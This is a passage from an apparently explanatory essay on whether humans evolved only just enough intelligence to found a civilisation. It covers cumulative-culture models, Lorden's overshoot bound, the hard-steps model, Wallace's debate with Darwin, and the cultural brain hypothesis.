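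Laboratory results are mixed. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which participants improved things such as paper planes or baskets and handed them on. Larger or partly connected groups made more progress, as did groups that could teach or talk. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew further over successive generations only when each person learned from one predecessor. With two or four predecessors, the planes did not improve, possibly because people had too much to remember.

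Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that small groups lose complicated skills. Population size and contact between groups probably matter in some conditions, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes that the effect may be stronger among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. Nobody has shown that they matter enough to explain why farming or industry began when it did.

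### Why some individual ability is still needed

Many species learn from others without building civilisations, so social learning alone is not enough. Chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. In about the same time, people went from bronze tools to spacecraft. Chimpanzees maintain simple traditions but do not seem to build on them without limit.

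The difference is not absolute. Bighorn sheep that conservationists moved to new areas did not migrate at first, but over decades their descendants became steadily better at reaching high pastures at the right time. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports that bees can learn behaviour from others that they would not work out alone. However, a single skill of this kind falls far short of a tradition that keeps growing, which needs both a supply of improvements and copying accurate enough to preserve them. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* describes accurate copying of complex skills as rare outside humans.

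Under Henrich's formula, a larger population cannot easily make up for a large lack of ability, because each further β of copying loss multiplies the required population by about 2.7. An ape with a copying loss of 20β would need more than 270 million learners in contact with one another. The 20β figure is invented, but the required population would grow by the same factor with each further β from any starting point.

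The ability in the formula is skill at copying, which may differ from skill at solving new problems. In some of the experiments, designs improved steadily even though participants did not understand why the better ones worked. But *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* suggests that judging when to improve a technique and when just to copy it takes mental abilities that few animals have. The two kinds of skill may also evolve together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) infer this in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* from the better problem-solving of the more sociable orangutan species. If the two skills can evolve separately, humans might be barely good enough at learning from others and much better than necessary at reasoning, or the reverse.

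### Is communication a gain that happens only once?

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky works through a related dispute as a series of objections and replies, starting from the fact that humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not. Humans are also far more numerous and communicate much better, so crediting more of the achievement to population and writing leaves less to credit to better brains.

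One reply is that these causes depend on each other. Even if engineers could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra. But another version of the objection is that a species may gain the ability to pool knowledge only once. If most of the human advantage came from that step, another improvement in brains of the same size would bring a much smaller gain.

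Yudkowsky answers that humans may not be far past this step, because talking and writing convey only a little of what a person knows. Compared with thousands of Einsteins who could share their thoughts directly, humans could be "1% over the threshold" rather than 99%.

The first 1% of pooled thinking might still be worth more than all the rest. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand individuals who pool 1% of their thinking could outdo a hundred million who pool none, but a thousand who pool everything might not outdo a hundred million who pool 1%. He cites the printing press as evidence against this view. It came long after speech and writing, but the returns that followed, including the industrial revolution, seem to have been larger.

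The printing press is only suggestive evidence, because the industrial revolution came roughly three centuries later and had many other causes. In Henrich's model, at least, better communication still helps after the threshold. With 4,000 learners, cutting the copying loss from 8β to 4β raises the gain per generation from 0.87β to 4.87β, if β stays the same. A real skill might have a ceiling that the formula leaves out.

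Yudkowsky is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed thresholds of this kind, but doubts that "such a young species" is already 99% past one rather than 10% or 0.03%. (He finds the similar idea that generality is all-or-nothing much less convincing.) His doubt is reasonable because selection is slow when each change depends on the one before. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations. If each change has a 3% advantage and takes 875 generations to spread, that is time for only about 14 such changes in a row. Language may be older than the species, which would allow more, but there is still no reason to expect selection to have come close to the best possible way of sharing knowledge.

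These percentages measure how close humans are to perfect communication, not how much less able a species could be and still build cities.

### The minimum as a trade-off

If ability, numbers and time can partly replace one another, no single level of ability is the minimum for an outcome. Suppose that farming requires a total gain in skill of 100β, and that Henrich's formula holds throughout:

| Typical copying loss | Learners in contact | Time to gain 100β |
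| --- | --- | --- |
| 8β | 4,000 | about 2,900 years |
| 8β | 800 | never |
| 8.8β | 4,000 | about 35,000 years |
| 8.8β | 40,000 | about 1,050 years |

The species with the larger copying loss can still reach farming. It takes about twelve times as long as the other species with the same number of learners, but gets there sooner with ten times as many. The minimum is therefore the lowest average ability at which a population of a given size, with a given amount of contact, reaches the outcome within a given time.

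Bostrom's phrase about the "stupidest possible" species doesn't specify a population size or a length of time. If it covers every species that could ever start a civilisation, including very numerous ones with a million years to do so, the minimum could be well below the human level. The claim that humans are near the minimum is more plausible if the minimum means the lowest ability with which a few thousand people, in contact with one another and living as human ancestors did, could have started a civilisation.

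## Why the first species across would be only just across

Fixing the size of the population and the time available gives the threshold a definite meaning, but it does not place humans near it. The first-crossing argument offers a reason to think they are. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The average ability of a lineage rises in small steps.
2. For a species living in a given way, there is a threshold for technological civilisation.
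3. Once a species crosses the threshold, civilisation follows quickly by the standards of evolution.
4. Its ability therefore has little time to rise further, and it is still only slightly above the threshold when civilisation arrives.

This argument covers only the founders of a civilisation. Technically Exists (2018) extends it to people alive today by adding that the roughly 12,000 years since farming began are too few for noticeable gains in ability. That depends on how fast ability rises.

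The first species across could overshoot the threshold in two ways. The generation that crosses it may land a little beyond it, and ability may keep rising during the delay before civilisation.

### The step that crosses the threshold

Selection raises a species' average ability slightly in each generation, while genetic drift moves it up or down at random. The average therefore behaves like a random walk with an upward trend.

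Lorden (1970), in *On Excess Over the Boundary*, proved a limit on how far such a walk lands beyond a boundary, on average, when it first crosses. The result helps to analyse statistical tests that stop collecting data once the evidence passes a set level. It applies to any random walk whose steps are independent, follow the same distribution and have a positive average. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, covers walks that can go down as well as up. If X is the change in one step, the limit is:

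mean overshoot ≤ E[(X⁺)²] / E[X]

E stands for the average, and X⁺ equals X when the step is upward and zero when it is downward. The limit is therefore the average of the squared upward steps divided by the average step, and it holds wherever the boundary lies.

The squares appear because long steps cross more boundaries than short ones. If a walk takes steps of 1 and 9 equally often, the steps of 9 cover nine-tenths of the ground, so a randomly placed boundary will usually fall inside one of them. The limit is then 8.2, although the average step is only 5.

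Suppose that selection raises a species' average ability by 0.001 SDs per generation, that heritability is 0.5 and that the effective population is 10,000. Drift adds a random change with a variance of 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005. A typical random change is the square root of this, about 0.007 SDs, or seven times the trend. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average squared upward step is about 0.000031. Dividing by 0.001 gives a limit of about 0.03 SDs, or half an IQ point. Including the squared downward steps gives a cruder limit of 0.05 SDs, still less than one point.

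The true average overshoot is smaller, roughly 0.004 SDs if the steps follow a bell curve. *Uniform Lorden-type bounds for overshoot moments for standard exponential families* (Kalimulina and Kelbert, 2026) shows that for a broad class of walks, the limit falls to about half when the boundary is far from the starting point. The overshoot also cannot be larger than the step that crosses the boundary, and with these numbers an upward step of 0.03 SDs would happen only about once in 50,000 generations.

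Less favourable assumptions change little. If average ability changed at random by 0.15 SDs per generation, which is Gingerich's estimate for brain volume, Lorden's limit would be 11 SDs, too loose to be useful. The actual average overshoot would still be below 0.1 SDs. A single powerful mutation would not produce a leap either. If it made its carriers one SD cleverer and gave them a 3% advantage, the population's average would rise by at most about 0.0075 SDs in any generation as the mutation spread.

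### The wait before civilisation

Almost all of the overshoot must therefore come from the delay. The amount it adds depends on the rate as well as on the length of time, and drift typically shifts the result by about 0.14 SDs either way over 10,000 years:

| Average rise per generation | Delay of 10,000 years | Delay of 100,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 SDs | 0.04 SDs | 0.4 SDs |
| 0.001 SDs | 0.4 SDs | 4 SDs |
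| 0.01 SDs | 4 SDs | 40 SDs |

The slowest rate is the long-run pace at which brain volume grew in Gingerich's fossil series. If ability rose no faster than that, a species would be only 6 IQ points above the threshold 100,000 years after crossing it. The fastest rate is what selection produces if each extra SD of ability brings 2% more surviving children. Sustained over the same period, it would raise ability by 40 SDs, which is unrealistic, so selection that strong would have to come in short bursts.

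The middle rate, 0.001 SDs per generation, is also fast compared with the fossil record. At that rate, brain volume would have increased by 128 SDs in 3.2 million years, but it increased by only about 13. However, ability could have risen faster than volume for a time.

The first-crossing argument depends on either a short delay or a slow rise in ability, and the speed at which technology spread after the first farms does not establish either.

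### Would a ceiling match the threshold?

In 2025, people in online debates used similar reasoning to argue that human ability was still rising when civilisation began. If ability had already reached evolutionary equilibrium, further gains would have reduced fitness as much as they increased it. The level at which this happens depends on the drawbacks of a better brain, such as its need for extra food, while the level needed for civilisation depends on the demands of farming and city life. Nothing obvious connects the two levels, so they would match only by luck.

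A species whose ceiling is below the threshold never founds a civilisation. A species whose ceiling is well above the threshold crosses it on the way up and, if civilisation follows quickly, is still getting cleverer when the first cities appear. Only a species whose ceiling is just above the threshold would be both newly civilised and at equilibrium. If, for illustration, the ceiling of a species capable of civilisation were equally likely to be anywhere up to 10 SDs above the threshold, the chance of it being within half an SD would be 5%.

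Yudkowsky also argued from coincidence in 2002, but he compared the human level with the limits on any possible mind. The 2025 version compares the threshold with the most that evolution can do for one species, which may be far below those limits.

The 2025 version is weak because it assumes that civilisation follows quickly once a species is capable of it. If an ice age kept a species from farming, its ability could reach its ceiling during the wait, and it would then found its civilisation at equilibrium without any coincidence. The argument therefore gives no independent reason to believe the delay was short. It does show that anyone who thinks human ability had stopped rising before civilisation must accept a long delay, a lucky match between the ceiling and the threshold, or some link between the two.

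### If civilisation ends selection for intelligence

The relaxed-selection argument supplies such a link. On this view, civilisation removes the pressure to become cleverer, so ability stops rising soon after a species crosses the threshold.

A short version of this argument is the "minimum viable intelligence" conjecture, from an online discussion. On this view, high enough intelligence leads to civilisation, civilisation leads to exponential technological progress, and enough technology removes the evolutionary pressure for higher intelligence. In any given environment, the minimum intelligence needed to start this process would then be roughly the maximum that evolution can produce. Cleverer species could evolve where the environment makes civilisation harder to start. The conjecture does not cover species that edit their own genes or connect their brains to computers.

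Miles describes two ceilings on intelligence. The lower one comes from the need to keep groups stable. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, and small groups limit the opportunities for it. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Human ancestors passed this ceiling when their brains became complex enough for shared concepts, which allowed groups of about a hundred relatives to become societies of many thousands. Miles concludes that, with language and life in such large groups, natural selection had nothing left to work on, so human intelligence has been at the upper ceiling ever since.

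#### How this differs from the first-crossing argument

Both arguments imply that a newly civilised species is near the minimum. In the first-crossing argument, selection may still favour intelligence but has not had time to add much. In the relaxed-selection argument, selection no longer favours intelligence, so extra time makes no difference.

A long delay before civilisation therefore affects these arguments differently. If a species' ability keeps rising while it waits for an ice age to end, the first-crossing argument fails. The online conjecture also fails, because it assumes selection continues until technology takes off. Miles's version could still hold if the species already had language and lived in large groups held together by culture during the wait.

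#### Why selection might not stop

The weak point is the inference that culture ended selection for intelligence. According to the breeder's equation, average ability keeps rising as long as cleverer people have more surviving children and pass on some of their ability. Living in a large society doesn't prevent either of these. Clever people might gain status and use it to raise more children, as one critic of the online conjecture objected. Culture could even strengthen selection. Yudkowsky points out that having the better brain is much more likely to decide competition between humans than between scorpions, for which armour matters more. Some evidence from ancient DNA also suggests that selection for intelligence continued after farming began.

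If selection stopped completely, average ability would probably fall slowly, because random mutations are more likely to harm a working brain than to improve it, and the harmful ones would build up. For ability to level off instead, selection would have to keep removing harmful variants but stop favouring helpful ones. That could happen if people well below average had fewer children, but people well above average had no more than anyone else. This is a more limited claim than saying that natural selection no longer acts on ability at all, and it needs its own evidence.

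Miles draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed human language as the last of eight major transitions in evolution. Mills and colleagues note that language fails the test biologists now tend to use, which is whether formerly independent organisms have become parts of a larger one. This dispute does not address who had more children, which matters more.

### Why nobody sees a cleverer rival

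Humans have no other civilised species to compare themselves with, and may be partly responsible for that. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupied the role of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species usually prevents others from evolving, most civilised species will find no equals around them, even if intelligence like theirs evolves fairly easily.

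Biologists have proposed similar explanations for other one-off events in evolution. Mills and colleagues describe how early photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, although existing life survived. They call this "pulling up the ladder", a phrase from earlier work, and suggest that humans may have done the same to their relatives. Human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among human relatives, with one species driving the rest to extinction. Whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals is still disputed.

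The absence of a cleverer species is therefore poor evidence that evolution cannot produce one. It is also no evidence that evolution can.

A species near the minimum could also found the first civilisation by pre-empting a cleverer one. In an invented example, two species on the same planet each gain 0.001 SDs of intelligence per 25-year generation. One crosses the threshold in a region with no plants worth farming. The other crosses 50,000 years later in a fertile valley and builds cities within 10,000 years. The city-builders are then 0.4 SDs above the threshold, and their neighbours are 2.4 SDs above it. If the city-builders take over the planet, the cleverer species never founds a civilisation. This can happen only when the obstacle to farming is local, because an ice age that prevented farming everywhere would give both species time to become more intelligent.

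### Where most observers live

Even if most civilised species are near the minimum, a randomly chosen member of a civilised species might not belong to one of them. Suppose that 90 of every 100 such species are near the minimum and 10 are far above it, but that each of the 10 has 1,000 times as many members over its history as each of the 90. A randomly chosen individual would then have about a 99% chance (10,000 in 10,090) of belonging to a species far above the minimum.

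To apply this to ourselves, we need a rule for reasoning about our place among observers. One candidate is the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The result depends heavily on the class. People know that they live within about 12,000 years of their species' first farms, so they might compare themselves only with others at that stage. If species that overshot have only twice as many members during that period as those that did not, the chance of being in one falls from 99% to 18%.

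Nobody knows whether cleverer founders would have larger populations. They might be better at growing food, or might invent devastating weapons sooner. Differences in population should make us less confident in the near-minimum claim, but they don't show which way to correct it.

Philosophers also disagree about the rule, and some add the Self-Indication Assumption, under which the fact that you exist favours hypotheses with many observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, with everyone in the reference class, the chance of heads is 100/101, because you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. With the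 Self-Indication Assumption, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The low room number exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

### The hard-steps model

Observer selection has mostly come up in a different debate, about how often intelligence evolves. As *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* explains, only an intelligent species can ask whether intelligence is hard to evolve, so the existence of humans reveals little about how hard it is. Chimpanzees add little evidence because they share recent ancestors with us. Octopuses are more informative because their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny animal that probably had a very simple nervous system.

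In 1983, Carter argued that intelligence is rare. He compared how long it took to evolve on Earth with how long the planet can support life. Shulman and Bostrom put these at about 4 billion and 5.5 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, people should expect to find themselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it is probably much longer, so life on most planets runs out of time before intelligence evolves, and Earth was lucky.

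In the hard-steps model that grew out of this, evolution must complete several improbable steps in order. A step is hard if its average waiting time, once its prerequisites are in place, is longer than the planet's habitable period.

#### The lockpicking example

The economist Robin Hanson explained the model with a lockpicker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly every attempt fails, but suppose you hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and you could not tell from these times which lock was the hardest. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

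Yudkowsky explains why with a simpler case. Lock A is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 200 hours, and lock B any time from 0 to 20 hours. The chance that A takes between 1.5 and 1.6 hours (1 in 2,000) and B takes between 0.4 and 0.5 hours (1 in 200) is 1 in 400,000. The chance is the same with the two times swapped. So among people who open both locks within two hours, A takes no longer than B on average, although it is ten times as hard.

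On planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps should likewise be spread fairly evenly through the habitable period, with a gap of similar length after the last one. The length of that final gap on Earth limits how many hard steps there can have been. Among planets that complete n hard steps in time, the share that do so within a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so f is 0.8. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of planets with intelligent life would have produced it this early.

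#### What the timing suggests about human evolution

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the evolution of humans shows that engineers could build a comparable machine. They infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. If seven steps fell at random over 5.5 billion years, the chance of two or more in a given six-million-year period would be about 1 in 40,000. The model therefore makes a long run of lucky steps in the recent evolution of the brain unlikely, although observer selection could still hide an extraordinary stroke of luck somewhere in the history of life. This gives some support to the premise that ability rose in small, ordinary steps.

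Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to contain a plausible hard step. That holds if the step first became possible when *Australopithecus* appeared. If everything it required had been in place for hundreds of millions of years, the step could have taken that long to occur and still have happened recently. *Computation complexity of AGI design* also tries to reconcile a hard step for intelligence with even spacing. It divides intelligence into an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part, whose appearance is the improbable step. The rapid gains in the human lineage could then come from the easy part.

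#### Doubts about hard steps

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five common candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as the model predicts. But the main reason to think each was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, which may be an illusion. For example, the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic structure from bacteria roughly 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. Biologists know of only three *Paulinella* species with this structure, and if these had died out long ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

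Mills and colleagues suggest that environmental changes determined the timing instead. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably had that much oxygen for only about the last 400 to 420 million years, or roughly 9% of Earth's history. This explains why humans did not evolve two billion years ago, but not why they took another 400 million years to evolve once there was enough oxygen. They expect that several environmental changes mattered together, and they do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

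The dispute is about how rare intelligence is, and it has much less bearing on how clever a newly civilised species would be. Whether a galaxy contains one civilisation or a million, the species that founded each one could have been barely above the threshold or far beyond it.

A hard step could still affect the level if it supplied one missing ability. Suppose a lineage needed language for civilisation, and language was extremely unlikely to evolve. Before language appeared, selection could go on improving the lineage's memory, planning and reasoning. When language did appear, the species might be only just good enough at speaking but much better at reasoning than civilisation required.

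## Whether selection can give a species more intelligence than it needs

While a species lacks a particular ability or a better climate, its other abilities keep improving only if the improvements still lead to more surviving offspring. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought that selection gives an animal only as much intelligence as its way of life requires. He thought humans had far more intelligence than hunting and gathering required, so he concluded that something other than selection must have produced it.

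### Wallace's problem

Wallace raised the difficulty at the end of a book review, *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species* (Wallace, 1869), and developed it in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (Wallace, 1870). He used skull measurements to estimate that the average brain sizes of apes, the peoples he called savages and "civilised" people were in the ratio 10 : 26 : 32. Many of these "savages" were hunter-gatherers, such as Aboriginal Australians and Andaman Islanders. Wallace believed their lives demanded hardly more thought than those of wolves or foxes, yet their brains seemed capable of advanced mathematics with enough training. He argued that selection should have given them only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape".

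Selection cannot prepare for the future, so Wallace reasoned that if an organ is useless when it first appears and becomes essential much later, some mind must have foreseen the later use. The human brain looked to him like an organ "prepared in advance" for civilisation, and he said much the same of the hand and the singing voice. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, as farmers guided the evolution of dairy cows.

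Before he saw the review, Darwin wrote to Wallace on 27 March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning their theory. On 14 April he wrote again, praising most of the review but saying he would have thought someone else had added the remarks on humans. He differed "grievously" from Wallace and saw no need for an additional cause.

Darwin replied publicly that foragers use their intelligence all the time. *The Descent of Man* (Darwin, 1871) lists their weapons, traps and canoes, and their use of fire to make tough roots digestible and poisonous ones safe. He attributed these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason. In the last chapter of the second edition (1874), he argued that language and the brain had improved each other, and that powers such as abstraction probably followed from improvements in other faculties.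 He credited the idea that early language was the main reason for the large human brain to *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), by the philosopher Chauncey Wright. Biologists now reject Darwin's view that people could inherit the effects of their parents' use of language, but selection could produce a similar feedback if better speakers had more surviving children.

Darwin had the stronger argument. Wallace's low opinion of foragers owed much to the racial prejudices of his time, and he wrongly claimed that their languages had no words for abstract ideas. His way of judging what an animal needs was also unreliable. In 1869 he thought that even apes and monkeys had better hands than they needed, and he concluded that selection alone could not have produced those either.

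Wallace also misapplied Darwin's rule that selection advances an animal only slightly beyond its fellows. A forager's fellows are other people, not apes, so thousands of small advances, each building on the last, could take a species far beyond an ape.

### Two kinds of surplus

Selection does not stop at the level of intelligence a species requires for survival, so talk of what it "needs" is misleading. A band of foragers might survive with much less intelligence than it has, and its cleverest members might still raise the most children.

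Wallace asked whether humans had more intelligence than foraging required. The near-minimum claim is about whether they had more than civilisation required, and the answers may differ. Suppose a species of foragers has an ability of 100 on an arbitrary scale, and all of it helps them forage. The species has no surplus in Wallace's sense. It is near the minimum if civilisation requires 98, but far above the minimum if civilisation requires only 60. Another species might also have an ability of 100 but use only 50 in foraging. It has a large surplus in Wallace's sense, but is still near the minimum if civilisation requires 98.

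Hunter-gatherers' children can learn mathematics at school, but this does not settle whether selection gave humans more intelligence than they needed, because learning algebra probably takes much less ability than inventing it.

### By-products

An ability that spread because of one use can have others. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared such by-products to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Building a dome on arches creates these spaces even if the builder doesn't want them for mosaics.

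The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an answer of this kind to Wallace's problem in 2010. He argued that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", which *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* explains as a way of life in which people adapt to their surroundings mainly by thinking. Flexible thinking had large drawbacks, but it solved so many problems that the benefits outweighed them. People could then apply it by analogy to subjects that no forager had dealt with. For example, a hunter who works out from a footprint how long ago an animal passed is inferring an unseen event from its traces, as a geologist does.

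Before there were farms, nobody could have more children by being a good farmer, so the abilities that made farming possible had to spread for other reasons. The founders of any first civilisation must depend on such by-products, whether their intelligence is barely or far above the threshold, so by-products alone are not evidence against the near-minimum claim.

By-products could take a species well past the threshold for civilisation if the original use kept rewarding extra ability beyond that point. Some uses would probably soon stop rewarding it. For example, once hunters can track nearly every animal they could hope to catch, better tracking brings in little more food.

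### Competition with other people

Competition between people has no such limit, because the rivals improve too. Skill at finding water stops mattering once everyone can find it, but when everyone gets better at outwitting their neighbours, nobody gains an advantage and the next improvement is as valuable as the last.

A simple invented model shows how far this could go. Suppose that an individual's fitness is:

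fitness = 1 + s(x − x̄) − (c/2)x²

Here x is the individual's ability, in SDs above a starting level, and x̄ is the population's average. The advantage of being one SD ahead of the average is s, and c determines how steeply the disadvantages of a better brain increase. Ability helps only by putting someone ahead of the average, so extra ability brings the same advantage however high the average has risen. The average stops rising at s/c, where the disadvantages of a little more ability equal the advantage.

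If s is 0.02 and c is 0.002, the average stops rising at 10 SDs above the starting level. Everyone then has about 10% fewer surviving children than if nobody had improved, and has gained no lead over their rivals. With a heritability of 0.5, the population gains 3.3 SDs in the first 10,000 years and is halfway to its limit after about 17,000 years.

This model does not include the demands of civilisation, so competition could in principle push a species far past the threshold, but it is doubtful that this happened in humans. In González-Forero's model, which uses measurements of how much energy brain tissue uses, conflict between individuals sets off arms races in brain size, but these do not lead to stable human-sized brains and bodies because such brains need too much energy. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, since individuals can rely on their partners' brains instead of growing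 their own. The model covers only competition over food, so rivalry over status or mates might have a different effect.

Comparisons between species link brain size more strongly to the search for food than to social life. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primate brain size was consistently associated with ecological factors, especially diet, with some evidence for sociality too. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* reports a clear link between brain size and the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard its food is to find. The link with population density, a rough measure of social complexity, was generally weaker.

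These correlations do not establish causes. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that large brains might have evolved for some other reason and then made larger groups possible. Human brains may also have grown for reasons that do not apply to other primates.

### Sexual selection

Individuals also compete to be chosen as mates. Darwin argued that if one sex preferred partners with a certain characteristic for many generations, the offspring would slowly but surely change. The statistician Ronald Fisher later explained how this process could reinforce itself. Suppose that some women prefer witty men, and that both wit and the preference are partly heritable. Women with the preference tend to have children with witty men, and many of those children inherit genes for both. When wit helps men have more children, the preference spreads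 along with it, which makes wit an even greater advantage. The process stops when the trait harms survival enough to cancel out its mating advantage.

*The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues that something like this happened in humans, because human intelligence seems to go far beyond what life on the savannah required. It also argues that savannah and forest differ too little to explain why chimpanzees and bonobos, which live in forests, did not become nearly as intelligent.

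The argument from the savannah has the same weakness as Wallace's, because it is hard to judge how much intelligence a way of life rewards. The comparison with chimpanzees assumes that a small difference in habitat can have only a small effect. If intelligence and culture reinforced each other, a small initial difference could have grown into a very large one.

Sexual selection could still be fast. Suppose men have 10% more children for each extra SD of ability, women's ability has no effect on how many children they have, and the genes involved raise ability in both sexes. With a heritability of 0.5, average ability would rise by 0.025 SDs per generation, or one SD in 1,000 years. If the drawbacks were small enough for this to continue, a species could go well past the threshold in a few thousand years.

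However, a preference has this effect only if the preferred individuals leave more children. If nearly everyone finds a partner and couples have similar numbers of children, choosiness mostly changes who pairs with whom. Darwin admitted he was unsure how the more attractive males would leave more offspring, except where males outnumber females or have several mates.

### Feedback between culture and brains

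Culture could also drive brain growth. Larger brains can hold more knowledge, and a large brain is more useful in a group with more knowledge to learn. *The origins of human cumulative culture* takes this view, arguing that advanced human thinking resulted from selection for passing on culture efficiently.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a simulation to find out when this feedback would take off. It has three basic assumptions:

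- Larger brains are costly, and the cost rises faster than brain size.
- Larger brains can hold more useful knowledge.
- Useful knowledge helps individuals to survive and have offspring.

On the simulation's scale, an individual with no knowledge has a 1% chance of dying before it can reproduce if its brain is size 10, a 25% chance at size 50, and a 100% chance at size 100. Knowledge lowers these risks, but an individual can't have more of it than its brain can hold.

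The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who have tiny brains and no knowledge. In each generation, individuals learn by themselves or copy a parent. They may then learn more on their own or from other members of the parents' generation. A tenth of them move to another group, and the survivors reproduce, with occasional mutations in brain size and how they learn. Groups with more knowledge can support more members. Each run lasts 200,000 generations, or 5 to 6 million years, about the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

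#### When brain growth takes off

In most runs, the simulated species went on learning mainly by themselves. In a few, knowledge accumulated, which favoured larger brains and better copying, which in turn led to more knowledge and larger groups. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of learning alone as much as the average member knew. Four conditions made this likely:

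- **Accurate copying.** If everyone starts by learning alone, copying has to be almost perfect. If copying is already widespread, learners need to acquire only about 85% of what their model knows. Even that is demanding, because at 85% a skill that passes through ten people without any improvement falls to 20% of its original level. At 99%, it keeps 90%.
- **Fairly good individual learning.** Someone has to discover things worth copying, but if learning alone works too well, there is little reason to copy.
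- **Knowledge that pays well.** A modest amount of knowledge has to improve survival enough to pay for a large brain.
- **Fairly equal reproduction.** The most knowledgeable individuals should have slightly more offspring than the rest, but not many more.

The last condition complicates the case for sexual selection. When a few individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but each individual learned alone. These populations had too little variation left for copying to spread, and they often died out. A species with intense competition for mates might therefore become very good at solving problems while making little progress towards civilisation.

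Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately made it difficult for copying to evolve, so they may have exaggerated how narrow the conditions are. They also kept the accuracy of copying fixed within each run and suspect it would have risen if it could evolve.

#### Whether the feedback creates a surplus

In the simulation, spare brain capacity is only a disadvantage. Among species that relied mainly on copying, brain size and knowledge were almost perfectly correlated (0.99, on logarithmic scales), and a species that lost its knowledge would evolve smaller brains. If human brains grew in this way, Wallace was wrong to think they were underused, because foragers filled them with what they had to know about plants, animals, tools and one another.

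Such a species could still be far above the threshold for civilisation, since an elaborate foraging culture might require a better brain than simple farming does. The model also assumes that a larger brain improves individual learning, even if it grew because of copying, so problem-solving ability would increase as a by-product. This assumption is reasonable, but because it is built into the model, the simulation cannot test whether copying and individual learning improve together.

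The growth levels off, with most traits stable by the end of the runs, because the disadvantages of a larger brain eventually outweigh the benefits. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that when brains reach a limit, for example because large heads make birth difficult, knowledge can keep growing through schooling and the division of labour.

The simulated species resemble real ones in some respects. Brain size and group size correlated at 0.72 among species that relied on copying and 0.42 among the others, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* extends the comparison to octopuses and their relatives, which are largely solitary. Such agreement makes the model plausible as a general account of brains, but it is weak evidence about what happened in the single lineage that led to humans.

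### Brain growth driven by foraging

González-Forero's models give the search for food a larger role. Individuals get energy by using skills to meet challenges alone, with a partner, against a rival, or as a pair against another pair. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, the 2018 version, by González-Forero and Andy Gardner, produced human-sized brains when about 60% of the challenges were ecological, such as foraging alone, 30% were cooperative, and 10% were between groups, with little competition between individuals.

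The 2018 version calculated only the end point of evolution, while the 2024 version follows the change over time. Under the conditions that best fit *Homo sapiens*, the average adult brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms and skill roughly doubles. This happens only if learning keeps bringing worthwhile rewards. González-Forero thinks it could do so because skilled individuals can go on learning from the knowledge of others. If the first few skills provide nearly all the food an individual can get, a large brain is not worth growing.

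This model has no direct selection for brain size or skill, as the genetic link with fertility implies. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call human brain size a possible spandrel. The brain is still useful in the model, because skills bring in the energy needed for growth and reproduction.

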